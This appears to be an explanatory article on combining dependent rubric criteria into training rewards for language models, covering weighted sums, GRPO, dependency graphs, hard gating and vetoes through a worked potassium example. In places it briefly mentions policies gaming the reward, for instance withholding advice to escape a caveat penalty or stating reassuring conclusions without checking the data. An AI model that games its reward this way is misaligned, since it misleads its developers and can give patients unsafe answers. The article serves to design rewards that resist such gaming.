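# Combining dependent rubric criteria into a reward for language model training: hard gating and soft discounting

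## How judged criteria become a training reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. AI developers adopted rubrics first to test language models and then to train them. In training, one model (the policy) answers a prompt, a second model (the judge) scores the answer on each criterion, and a formula turns the scores into a reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to produce high-reward answers more often.

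In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. Rubrics can provide a reward for tasks that have no comparable check, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores as the reward in medicine and science, and pointed out that automatic checking is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

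Developers who build such a reward choose which criteria the judge checks and how to combine the verdicts into a number. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training on clinical questions, most research has gone into writing better criteria, while the combining rule has barely changed. That rule matters most when the criteria depend on one another, so that meeting one deserves credit only if the response also meets another.

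### A rubric with four criteria

Suppose a user has leg cramps and a blood potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L, and asks whether the potassium explains the cramps. The policy replies that low potassium is probably not to blame, suggests a muscle strain and recommends warm compresses. It never clearly says that 3.9 is a normal level. The judge scores the reply on four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Weight × score |
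|---|---|---|---|
| A. Says that the level is normal | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B. Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C. Suggests a muscle strain | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| D. Adds that warm compresses may help | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 10 | | 6.2 |

The criteria come from a prompt for GEAR, the method of combining dependent criteria in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026). GEAR uses the prompt to have a model label the dependencies in a rubric. In the prompt's examples, B depends strongly on A, and D depends weakly on C. The weights and the judge's scores are invented.

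Rubrics in practice tend to be longer. Gunjal and colleagues asked a model to write between 7 and 20 criteria per question and got 7.5 on average. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, averages about 11.5 criteria per conversation. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, for a question about a sodium bicarbonate dose, gives 5 points for the right formula and 2 for noting how severe the patient's condition is. It takes off 1 for recommending the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of overcorrection.

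### From a response to a set of scores

The judge is usually an ordinary language model with a careful prompt. In the HealthBench experiments of Lv and colleagues, it reads the conversation, the response and at most four criteria at a time. For each criterion, it returns a yes or no and a probability that the response meets it. For a criterion with a negative weight, "yes" means that the fault is present, so a high probability counts against the response.

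Other projects use coarser scales. Gunjal and colleagues score each criterion 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also lets the judge give half credit.

Developers can also calculate a score from the judge's internal probabilities instead of asking it for one. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the log-probability that the judge answers "No" from the log-probability that it answers "Yes". A positive difference means the judge is more likely to answer "Yes" than "No". Developers can use the difference directly, keep only its sign, or convert it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function.

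Squeezing the difference into a probability loses more information than one might expect. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of about 2.2. With Mistral-7B as judge, Fan and colleagues measured an average gap of about 22 between responses that met a criterion and responses that did not. At that size, the sigmoid returns almost exactly 0 or 1, which is close to a yes-or-no verdict. The scores in the potassium example are much less extreme. Even so, a score of 0.2 on criterion A doesn't necessarily mean that the response has a 20% chance of meeting it. Lv and colleagues warn that their judge's soft scores may not be calibrated probabilities.

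### From a set of scores to one number

Reinforcement learning needs a single number per response to determine which responses to make more likely, and by how much. Four separate scores are not enough, because one response may do well on A and badly on C while another does the reverse.

The usual way to get one is the weighted sum. Write $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ for the judge's score on it. The reward is

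$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator sums weight times score over all criteria. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a response that earns every point and incurs no penalty gets exactly 1. For the potassium reply, the reward is 6.2 / 10 = 0.62.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the same formula but limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a response whose faults outweigh its merits gets 0 rather than a negative reward. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights in training by wording criteria about faults positively, as in "avoids misinformation". They also replace the numerical weights with a fixed value for each category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoided pitfalls.

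With yes-or-no verdicts, the sum can give different replies the same reward. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, four verdicts have sixteen possible combinations but only eleven possible totals. If the judge's scores in the example are turned into verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5, the reply fails A, passes the rest and gets 0.60. A reply that passes A and C but fails B and D also gets 0.60. Such ties make it harder to rank responses correctly. Fan and colleagues measured how often the reward put a whole set of candidate responses in the right order on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for each criterion. With Mistral-7B as judge, the sigmoid scores did so for 74.6% of the sets and yes-or-no verdicts for only 31.4%.

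A criterion's effective weight can also differ from its written weight. Meeting a criterion raises the reward by its weight times the resulting increase in the judge's score, which Fan and colleagues call the reward gain. Suppose the judge is unsure about A, so its score for A rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 when a response says that the level is normal, while D is easy to spot and its score rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Then A adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points and D adds 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 points, although the rubric's writer wanted A to count four times as much.

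When Fan and colleagues evened out the gains across criteria, the results mostly got worse, even when they used the true labels. On PointRubric, the share of sets in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for the raw scores, partly because dividing by a small gain amplifies the judge's noise on that criterion.

### Asking for one overall score instead

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and all the criteria, and returns one overall score, a whole number from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to consider the criteria "holistically". The training code then rescales the score to between 0 and 1.

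If the judge gives a single overall score, developers don't have to choose weights. The judge can also lower the score when it notices that B makes little sense without A, even if it wasn't instructed to. But nobody can see how it arrived at a 7. Gunjal and colleagues got better overall results with this implicit variant, but they describe the explicit one, which uses weights, as easier to interpret, though harder to tune.

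Per-criterion scores preserve information that an overall score loses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a response that reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Separate verdicts show that the reasoning failed, and developers can use them to find the criteria that the judge gets wrong. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) informally analyzes a judge that compares two responses and argues that a single verdict dilutes each criterion. When the judge weighs *K* equally important criteria together, a difference on one of them contributes only 1/*K* of its size to the verdict, combined with the differences on all the others. The policy is trained only on the verdict, which does not identify the criterion that decided it.

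A weighted sum also gives the policy a single number, so attributing the reward to particular criteria is about as hard as with one overall score. But when a judge scores each criterion separately, developers can change how the scores are combined. Rules for dependent criteria, such as hard gating and soft discounting, apply at this step, so they can't be used if the judge returns only an overall score.

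### How GRPO uses the reward

The most common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Eight of the nineteen methods in a table in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) use it, more than use any other optimiser. *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as a less compute-intensive version of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

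One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, Gunjal and colleagues 16, Lv and colleagues 8.
2. The judge and the combining rule give each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
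5. It changes the policy so that responses above the mean become more probable and responses below the mean less probable.

Steps 3 and 4 give the group-normalised advantage. For response $i$ in a group with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

A group might contain four answers to the potassium question. The first is the reply from the example. The second meets all four criteria and scores 0.9 on each. The third covers only the strain and the compresses, and scores 0.1 on A and B and 0.9 on C and D. The fourth gives low potassium as the cause, recommends bananas, and scores 0.1 on all four criteria. The mean reward is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.30.

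| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The example reply | 0.62 | +0.13 | +0.43 |
| 2. Meets all four criteria | 0.90 | +0.41 | +1.37 |
| 3. Strain and compresses only | 0.34 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| 4. Blames low potassium | 0.10 | −0.39 | −1.30 |

The update pushes hardest towards the second response and away from the fourth, and mildly towards the first. When rewards arrive at the end, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response that response's advantage. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes how, in a close relative of GRPO, tokens that lead to good outcomes become more likely and the others less likely, with equal weight on every step. So the sentence about potassium in the first response gets the same push as the sentence about compresses.

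GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the original version also applies a penalty, the KL term, when the policy drifts away from a reference model. This penalty is now used less often. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists it as off by default.

If all four responses get the same reward, step 3 gives only zeros and the standard deviation is also zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case, and a short proof in *ExTra* (2026) confirms that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. Only the KL penalty remains, if there is one. This happens whether the four responses were all excellent or all terrible. Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of such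 groups. A combining rule can also create them. If faults outweigh merits in all four responses, a rule that sets negative rewards to zero gives each response 0, however much they differ.

Unless all the rewards are equal, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between them. If two responses get 0.62 and the other two get 0.61, the advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. A difference of 0.01 caused by judge noise or unearned credit can then determine the direction of a whole update. *GDPO* (2026) describes a related problem with using GRPO on several rewards, where a pair of responses with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with totals of 0 and 2. It normalises each reward separately before adding them up. Developers can also switch off the division, as the Hugging Face documentation explains, but the size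 of an update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards.

With the division switched on, that scale doesn't affect the advantages, because all responses in a group share one rubric and dividing their sums by 10 shrinks the mean and the spread by the same factor. Only the differences between the responses' rewards matter, and in the potassium group these depend heavily on B. It contributes 0.27 to the first response's reward, about twice the 0.13 by which that reward exceeds the mean.

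## What it means for one criterion to depend on another

A weighted sum counts each criterion's points separately. *ExecRubrics* (2026), a paper on scoring long answers with executable checks, points out that this assumes criteria contribute "independently and linearly" to the score. The assumption fails for the potassium reply. B, the conclusion that low potassium is an unlikely cause, contributes 0.27 of the 0.62 reward, or over 40%. But the reason to believe B is that 3.9 mmol/L is a normal level, which is criterion A. The reply scores only 0.2 on A, so it gives no clear grounds for B.

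Lv and colleagues call it false credit propagation when a criterion raises or lowers the reward even though the response doesn't meet the condition for that criterion to count.

### False credit propagation

This can happen even when the judge is right that the reply never clearly calls the level normal and that it describes low potassium as an unlikely cause. The error comes from adding the two scores without checking one against the other, so a more careful judge wouldn't help. The judge prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) requires three scores per criterion (correctness, coverage and support from the evidence) and warns that confidence and "topical overlap" don't count as meeting the criterion. These instructions can catch an overly generous verdict, but B's score of 0.9 isn't overly generous.

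Without the 0.27, the reply would score 0.35, below the group mean of 0.42, and GRPO would train the policy to make it less likely instead of more likely.

In this one reply, B is true and useful to the patient with or without A. But the policy may learn to state the reassuring conclusion without reading the lab value, which could produce a dangerous answer for a patient whose level is low, such as 2.9.

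Penalties can go wrong in the same way. Lv and colleagues give the example of a penalty for leaving out a caveat about medical uncertainty, which makes sense mainly when the response gives clinical advice. Suppose the potassium rubric had a fifth criterion, "offers no caveat about uncertainty", with a weight of −2. A response that only asks about kidney disease and current medication gives no advice that needs a caveat. The judge correctly finds no caveat and scores the fault at 0.9, which lowers the weighted sum by 0.18, so training discourages the policy from asking first.

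Grading an empty answer is an easy way to find some unearned penalties. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on clinical evidence, reports that on 14 of 30 questions its judge penalized an empty answer for refusing to answer. The judge had mistaken the empty answer for a refusal, and clearer wording fixed the error. Rewording could also fix the caveat penalty, for instance to "gives clinical advice without a caveat".

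Lv and colleagues measured how much a weighted sum leaks for every pair of linked criteria in which the child scored at least 0.5 and the parent scored less. Leakage is the child's weight times its score, divided by the total positive weight. It averaged 0.092 per pair, about a third of the 0.27 that B leaks in the potassium reply. They also had people label 300 pairs by hand. Leakage averaged 0.082 in the pairs whose parent had failed by those labels, so the effect is not just an artefact of a noisy judge.

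### Weak and strong prerequisites

Researchers who evaluate image generators encountered this problem before rubric rewards existed. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) checked images against their text prompts with questions such as "is there a motorcycle?" and "is the motorcycle blue?". The model that answered them sometimes said no to the first question and yes to the second. They fixed this with a dependency graph, which skips the question about colour if there is no motorcycle.

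Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, applied the idea to text. When an instruction sets several tasks in sequence, a "no" on one task also changes the answers for the next task to "no". To test this against human judgement, they had people compare 500 pairs of responses. Agreement with these people was 0.614 for scores that took the dependencies into account, 0.574 for scores that ignored them, and 0.512 for a single overall score. The gain is modest, but it suggests that people also discount a later step when an earlier one has failed.

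A colour needs an object, so that dependence is absolute, but rubric criteria often depend on each other only to a degree. Lv and colleagues distinguish two strengths of dependence. If the parent is a strong prerequisite, the child should usually earn little or nothing when the response fails the parent. If the parent is a weak prerequisite, the child makes more sense when the response meets the parent, but it can earn partial credit otherwise. A is a strong prerequisite of B. C, the suggestion of a muscle strain, is only a weak prerequisite of D, because warm compresses may ease a cramp even if the reply never names the strain.

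One can choose the label by imagining a response that meets the child criterion but fails the parent, and asking how much meeting the child still helps the reader. The answer depends on the field. In their instructions for legal questions, Lv and colleagues treat a summary of the facts as a common prerequisite for legal reasoning. The reasoning supports the conclusion, but a conclusion can be partly right without complete reasoning. In writing tasks, format, style and length are usually independent of other criteria.

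Prerequisites apply in one direction. A is worth its 4 points whether or not the reply also meets B, and GEAR changes only the contribution of B, the child criterion.

### Activation conditions

An activation condition determines whether a criterion applies to a response. If the condition isn't met, the child criterion is irrelevant and the response may have nothing wrong with it, whereas a response that fails a prerequisite is missing something it needed.

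Often the prompt determines whether a criterion applies. One instruction in Wen and colleagues' benchmark asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and otherwise in Chinese. If the painting is the *Mona Lisa*, which contains no animal, the requirements on the English version never apply. *EvidenceAgentBench* decides which criteria apply when it builds each rubric. Only 34 of its 65 questions have a criterion about downgrading, because the source abstracts for the others give no reason for it.

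Developers also have to decide what happens to the points of a criterion that doesn't apply. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the applicable criteria, so each is worth 14.3 points if seven apply. In GEAR, an inapplicable criterion adds nothing to the score, but its weight, if positive, stays in the denominator. When the prompt alone determines whether a criterion applies, GRPO gives the same advantages whether or not the weight stays in the denominator.

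### Parts of one decision

Some criteria are jointly necessary, so meeting one is worth nothing unless the other is also met. For example, a prescription is wrong if either the dose or the interval between doses is wrong. Neither criterion is the parent of the other, and a reward rule that reflects this gives credit for both or for neither.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds this pattern in clinical protocols. Triage, for example, has three phases: ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. Within a phase, a response can't make up for one missed requirement by meeting others, but a weighted sum scores it as if it could. With equal weights, a reminder to stay hydrated adds as much to the score as the correct triage decision, though a model can produce the reminder with almost no effort. To encode joint necessity, developers only have to sort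 the criteria into groups, not label relations between pairs.

Advice on rubric writing differs on how finely to split criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists bundled criteria as a defect, giving the example of a single 10-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) objects that splitting criteria as finely as possible "degrades the signal", and aims for the smallest unit that still means something. The two positions are compatible if criteria are split only where a part is useful by itself. An accurate but dull summary is still useful, so accuracy deserves its own points, whereas the parts of a prescription belong together because half a prescription isn't useful.

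### Priority

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* divides criteria into essential and additional ones. Additional criteria should refine the score only once the response meets the essential ones.

One criterion can take priority over another even when their content is unrelated. In the potassium group, the third reply covers only the strain and the compresses. It gets 0.34, of which 0.27 comes from C and D. That advice doesn't rest on A or B, and it is as good as it would be in a complete answer. But the user asked about potassium, so if A and B are essential, the reply shouldn't get points for extras unless it first meets those two criteria.

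Weights alone can't guarantee this. With Gunjal and colleagues' fixed weights, four optional criteria together outweigh an essential one.

### Overlapping criteria

Criteria can also be met together because they measure nearly the same thing. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes two answers to a question about longer hours. One explains the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative, but it makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria, so it scores higher when all criteria are weighted equally.

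Gating or discounting would not help, because a response that meets one of the overlapping criteria usually meets the others too, so no parent fails and the response still gets credit three times. Developers have to find the overlapping criteria before they can merge or reweight them. The filter in *CriterAlign* (2026) treats a new criterion as redundant if it has the same intent as an existing one, is a narrower or broader version of it, or shares at least 70% of its meaning. *ConRub-Med* (2026) groups criteria from several models when they test the same fact. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) removes redundant criteria and adjusts the weights of correlated ones.

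*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria during training to reduce overfitting, but overlapping criteria make this less effective. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is independently dropped half the time, the requirement disappears in only one case out of eight. The method can therefore drop all three together.

Some methods keep overlapping criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from several roles and deletes only exact duplicates. If several roles independently produce a similar criterion, their agreement may be a sign that it matters.

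Correlation between criteria has had more attention than prerequisites. Of the nineteen methods in Shan and Shao's table, one uses weights that account for correlation, and none is listed with a rule for prerequisites or activation conditions.

### Criteria that indicate one underlying quality

Verdicts on different criteria can correlate even when no criterion depends on another, because better responses tend to meet more criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward on this observation. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam, with each verdict as evidence about a hidden quality $z$ of the response. The reward is an estimate of $z$.

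The model has two parameters per criterion:

$$P(\text{response meets criterion } j) = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply that chance rises around this point. For a criterion with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, responses of quality 0, 1 and 2 pass with probabilities of 16%, 50% and 84%. With discrimination 2, the probabilities are 2%, 50% and 98%, so the verdict separates good responses from mediocre ones more reliably.

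A small network predicts both parameters from the prompt and the criterion's text, and is updated on new verdicts during training. The method then finds the quality $z$ that best fits all the verdicts on a response, given a normal prior on $z$ centered at zero.

This can reverse the order that a prerequisite requires. Suppose an easy criterion has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 2, both have discrimination 1, and the assumed spread of quality is 1. A response that meets only the easy criterion then gets about 0.43, and one that meets only the hard criterion gets about 0.62, because passing a hard test is stronger evidence of quality. But if the easy criterion is a strong prerequisite of the hard one, as "states that the level is normal" might be for a demanding conclusion, the response that meets only the hard criterion should get less than the one that meets only the easy criterion.

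The model also assumes local independence, which means that among responses of equal quality, the verdict on one criterion carries no information about the verdict on another. Yazdani and colleagues tested this and found that the estimated quality accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest came from overlap between criteria. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share with leftover redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance. Among the least similar pairs, it was within 0.7 points of chance.

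Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained on this reward than when trained on the weighted sum. Of two other policies, one satisfied 0.2 points fewer and the other 0.1 points more. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences mean little. The method suits rubrics in which every criterion measures roughly the same thing, but it cannot represent one criterion's value depending on another.

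### Alternatives and conflicts

Some criteria are alternatives, meaning that a response needs to meet only one of them. Suppose a rubric for a mathematical proof had one criterion for a proof by induction and another for a proof by contradiction. A weighted sum would give a complete proof by either method only half the credit. Requiring both methods before crediting the final result would be worse, because nearly every correct proof uses only one and would lose that credit too. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, avoids the problem by using milestones that any valid method can reach.

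Criteria can also contradict each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reports a case from training a model to detect humour. A generator that added criteria during training copied two existing ones word for word but with the opposite sign, so each original and its copy cancelled out. The paper notes that each pair still adds to the denominator, which does little harm in GRPO. The cancellation was harmful because both originals favoured the correct label, "not humour", and no longer distinguished one response from another. The three remaining criteria wrongly assumed that the clip was funny.

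A person, not a combining rule, has to decide which of two conflicting criteria is right. Lv and colleagues state that GEAR does not cover alternatives, mutually exclusive criteria, or cases where one criterion may legitimately compensate for another.

### Building the dependency graph

GEAR needs to know which criteria depend on which. Lv and colleagues have Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work this out once per rubric before training starts:

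1. The model gives each criterion a role. Core criteria are main requirements, additional ones are helpful refinements, penalties describe faults, and applicability criteria state when another criterion is relevant.
2. The roles limit which pairs come into question. A core criterion can be a prerequisite of another core criterion, an additional one or a penalty. An applicability criterion can activate an additional criterion or a penalty. D, a refinement, can never be a prerequisite of A.
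3. For each remaining pair, the model chooses one of four labels: weak prerequisite, strong prerequisite, activation or none. Its instructions warn against linking criteria just because they share a topic.
4. A program removes invalid links and then breaks cycles by deleting redundant or less important links. If A depended on B and B on A, the reward calculation could not start, because it has to adjust each parent before its children.

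The model is given the conversation and the rubric but no candidate responses, so the graph is the same for every response to a prompt and can't favour any of them. But a wrong link also stays in place and distorts the reward every time that prompt comes up in training.

| Benchmark | Criteria per rubric | Candidate links | Links kept | Rubrics with at least one link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 11.48 | 21.36 | 10.92 | 91.8% |
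| WritingBench (writing) | 5.00 | 5.74 | 2.86 | 78.6% |
| PLawBench (law) | 4.00 | 3.82 | 1.94 | 71.2% |

By this count, dependence is normal in medical rubrics, which average nearly one link per criterion. Of the dependent criteria, 70.0% have one parent, 24.4% have two and 5.6% have more.

These numbers depend on the accuracy of the labels, so Lv and colleagues had two annotators check 180 of the links, 60 from each benchmark. The annotators judged 91.7% to be real dependencies and 87.3% of those to have the right type, so about 80% of the sample was right in both respects. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond chance, was 0.80, a high value.

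The audit covered only links the model had kept, so it can't show how many real dependencies the model missed. Each missed dependency leaves false credit in the reward, just as a weighted sum does.

### When the response controls the condition

Lv and colleagues illustrate activation conditions with a parent criterion, "Mentions the patient is pregnant", and a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. The drug is unsafe because the patient is pregnant, whether or not the response mentions it, but the parent criterion is met only if the response does. The labels don't capture this difference.

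Suppose the user has said that she is pregnant. One response acknowledges this and recommends the unsafe drug anyway. Another recommends the same drug without mentioning the pregnancy. Taken literally, the rule applies the full penalty to the first response. It applies none to the second, which is if anything more careless, because that response fails the activation condition.

Here the condition should come from the prompt. A developer can check the conversation for it before training and keep the penalty in the rubric whenever the patient is pregnant, just as *EvidenceAgentBench* includes a criterion only where the source requires it. The same applies to another of Lv and colleagues' examples, a criterion stating that the user is asking for personal medical advice.

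The caveat about uncertainty, by contrast, is needed only if the response gives clinical advice, which cannot be known in advance. A response that gives no advice should not be penalized for omitting the caveat, so the policy may learn to avoid the penalty by withholding advice. This does little harm if another criterion rewards giving advice, but it does a lot of harm otherwise. Dividing the points only among applicable criteria adds a second incentive, since a response could raise its score by making difficult criteria inapplicable.

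The audit prompt in *ConRub-Med* checks for a related fault. It flags negative criteria that reward "absence, silence, or non-mention" unless they require the response to state a real safety fact. GEAR's graph has no similar check and labels both the pregnancy condition and the caveat condition "activation".

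## Hard gating: no credit unless the parent criterion is met

A hard gate gives no credit for a child criterion if the parent's score is below a threshold, however well the response does on the child. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The potassium reply scores only 0.2 on A (the statement that the level is normal), so it fails A and gets no credit for B, the conclusion that depends on A.

### What the gate sets to zero

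The narrowest gate removes only the child's contribution:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if every parent of criterion $i$ scores at least the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Criteria without parents always have $g_i = 1$. The potassium reply loses its 2.7 points for B, and its reward falls from 0.62 to 0.35.

Lv and colleagues treat hard gating as a limiting case of GEAR, in which every parent either passes or fails and a child gets no credit if its parent fails. GEAR adjusts parents before their children, so a failure passes down a chain. If a fifth criterion depended on B, the reply would lose credit for that one too. Hard gating also treats weak prerequisites like strong ones, so a reply that recommends compresses without naming the strain gets no credit for D.

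A wider gate gives essential criteria priority by removing credit for all additional criteria when an essential one fails. If A and B are essential, the potassium reply keeps its points for those two and loses its points for C and D. Its score is again 0.35, but only because B happens to contribute as many points as C and D together.

The widest gate is a veto, which sets the whole reward to zero if the parent criterion is not met. Under a veto on A, the reply gets 0. The table shows the reward under each rule for the four answers from the potassium group, with the group-normalised advantage in brackets.

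| Response | Weighted sum | Child only | All additional criteria | Veto on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The example reply | 0.62 (+0.43) | 0.35 (−0.18) | 0.35 (+0.01) | 0 (−0.58) |
| 2. Meets all four criteria | 0.90 (+1.37) | 0.90 (+1.61) | 0.90 (+1.63) | 0.90 (+1.73) |
| 3. Strain and compresses only | 0.34 (−0.50) | 0.31 (−0.31) | 0.07 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.58) |
| 4. Blames low potassium | 0.10 (−1.30) | 0.06 (−1.13) | 0.07 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.58) |

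Every gate removes the incentive to write the example reply, but they rank the weaker answers differently. The child gate still scores harmless advice about compresses above the answer that gives low potassium as the cause and recommends bananas. The priority gate scores those two equally, since neither says anything correct about potassium. The veto also gives the example reply the same score as the answer recommending bananas, even though the example reply has the right conclusion.

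A veto that multiplies the reward by zero penalizes a response only if its reward would otherwise be positive. If other penalties have already lowered the reward to −0.1, the veto raises it to 0.

### Vetoes against faults

A veto suits faults that no amount of merit should offset. *CARE* (2026), a method that revises rubrics over the course of training, reserves it for criteria directed against reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the reward without making the response better. Its formula multiplies the ordinary reward by the scores on all these criteria:

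$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \times \prod_{r \in \text{Resist}} s_r$$

Each $s_r$ is 1 if the response respects the constraint and 0 if it breaks it, so a single violation makes the product zero. *CARE* cites earlier methods that used veto-style rewards successfully, including Rubicon, which Huang and colleagues described in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (August 2025).

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Half of the reward comes from the final answer and half from the weighted share of positive criteria that the response meets. The rubrics also list pitfalls, such as a typical hallucination, with a weight of −1 or −2. But the size of that weight makes no difference in training, because any confirmed pitfall removes the credit for both the answer and the positive criteria.

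Judge calls sometimes fail for technical reasons, so Tian and colleagues retry a failed call up to three times. If a pitfall still has no verdict, they treat it as unconfirmed and don't apply the veto. In the version that adds all scores into one number, a positive criterion without a verdict scores zero. A technical failure can therefore remove one criterion's points from a response, but never its whole reward.

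The same rubrics contain essential criteria, which earn weighted partial credit in the reward formula, just like optional ones. But the prompt that generates the rubrics describes an essential criterion as the "validity floor" of a response, which implies that failing one should also trigger a veto.

The model trained with scores added up this way averaged 67.74 on the benchmarks, compared with 66.25 for training on the final answer alone. The difference reflects the whole rubric, including its partial credit, not just the veto.

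### Vetoes on missing requirements

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does apply a veto to essential criteria. It counts a score below 0.5 as a failure and a score from 0.5 up to but not including 1 as partial success. The reward becomes zero in either of two cases:

- at least one essential criterion fails, or
- two or more essential criteria are only partial successes.

The rule allows one partial success. It goes further than the priority gate because it multiplies the entire weighted sum, so a response that meets four essential criteria and fails the fifth also loses its points for the four. A separate veto gives zero to responses with repetition loops or mixed languages, and responses over the length limit also get zero.

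The thresholds are stricter than they look because the method first rescales each criterion's scores within the group. Raw scores for tasks such as text recognition often bunch together above 0.9, and rescaling spreads them out so that their differences are large enough for GRPO to use. Unless all responses in a group score the same, only the best one can get a 1. If a response makes one small mistake in each of two essential passages, and other responses in the group get each passage exactly right, both of its scores fall below 1 and count as partial successes, so the reward is zero.

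The training set keeps only prompts on which at least one of eight answers from the untrained model got no credit on an essential criterion, so that these criteria distinguish between responses. Across three training sets, the method's average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than that of ordinary training on checkable answers. This gain is for the whole method, which changes how the judge scores each criterion in addition to gating the reward.

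*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, illustrates how a veto can reshape scores. Agents earn partial credit for the requirements they meet, but failing a mandatory one sets the score to zero. Four models attempted each of 50 simulated banking tasks eight times. Of the 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 got full marks and only 130 landed in between, so the results were close to pass or fail even though the rules allow partial credit.

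Some attempts that score zero contain a good deal of correct work. In the single-turn tasks, an agent must reach the right main decision and carry out the required actions. Of the 399 attempts that scored zero, 173 reached the right decision but did not complete the actions.

A veto also treats small and large failures alike. In one task, an agent transferred $51,800 when the bank had approved $43,650. In another, agents paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. Both errors broke a mandatory requirement and scored zero. That may be right for a bank, since any payment that differs from the approved amount is unauthorised, but it would be harsh for most rubric criteria.

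### Building gates from ready-made parts

OpenEnv, a library for building training environments for AI agents, has built-in functions for gating, which Hugging Face's *Rubrics* tutorial explains. `Gate` takes one criterion and a threshold. It returns 0 if the criterion's score is below the threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. `Sequential` takes several criteria in order. It returns 0 as soon as one of them scores 0 and skips the rest, which avoids unnecessary slow tests and judge calls.

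The tutorial combines them for a programming task. The code must first compile and then pass at least half of the tests. If it does, its reward is a weighted sum, with 70% for tests and 30% for style. Code with good style that passes 49% of the tests gets 0, while the same style with 50% of the tests passed gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

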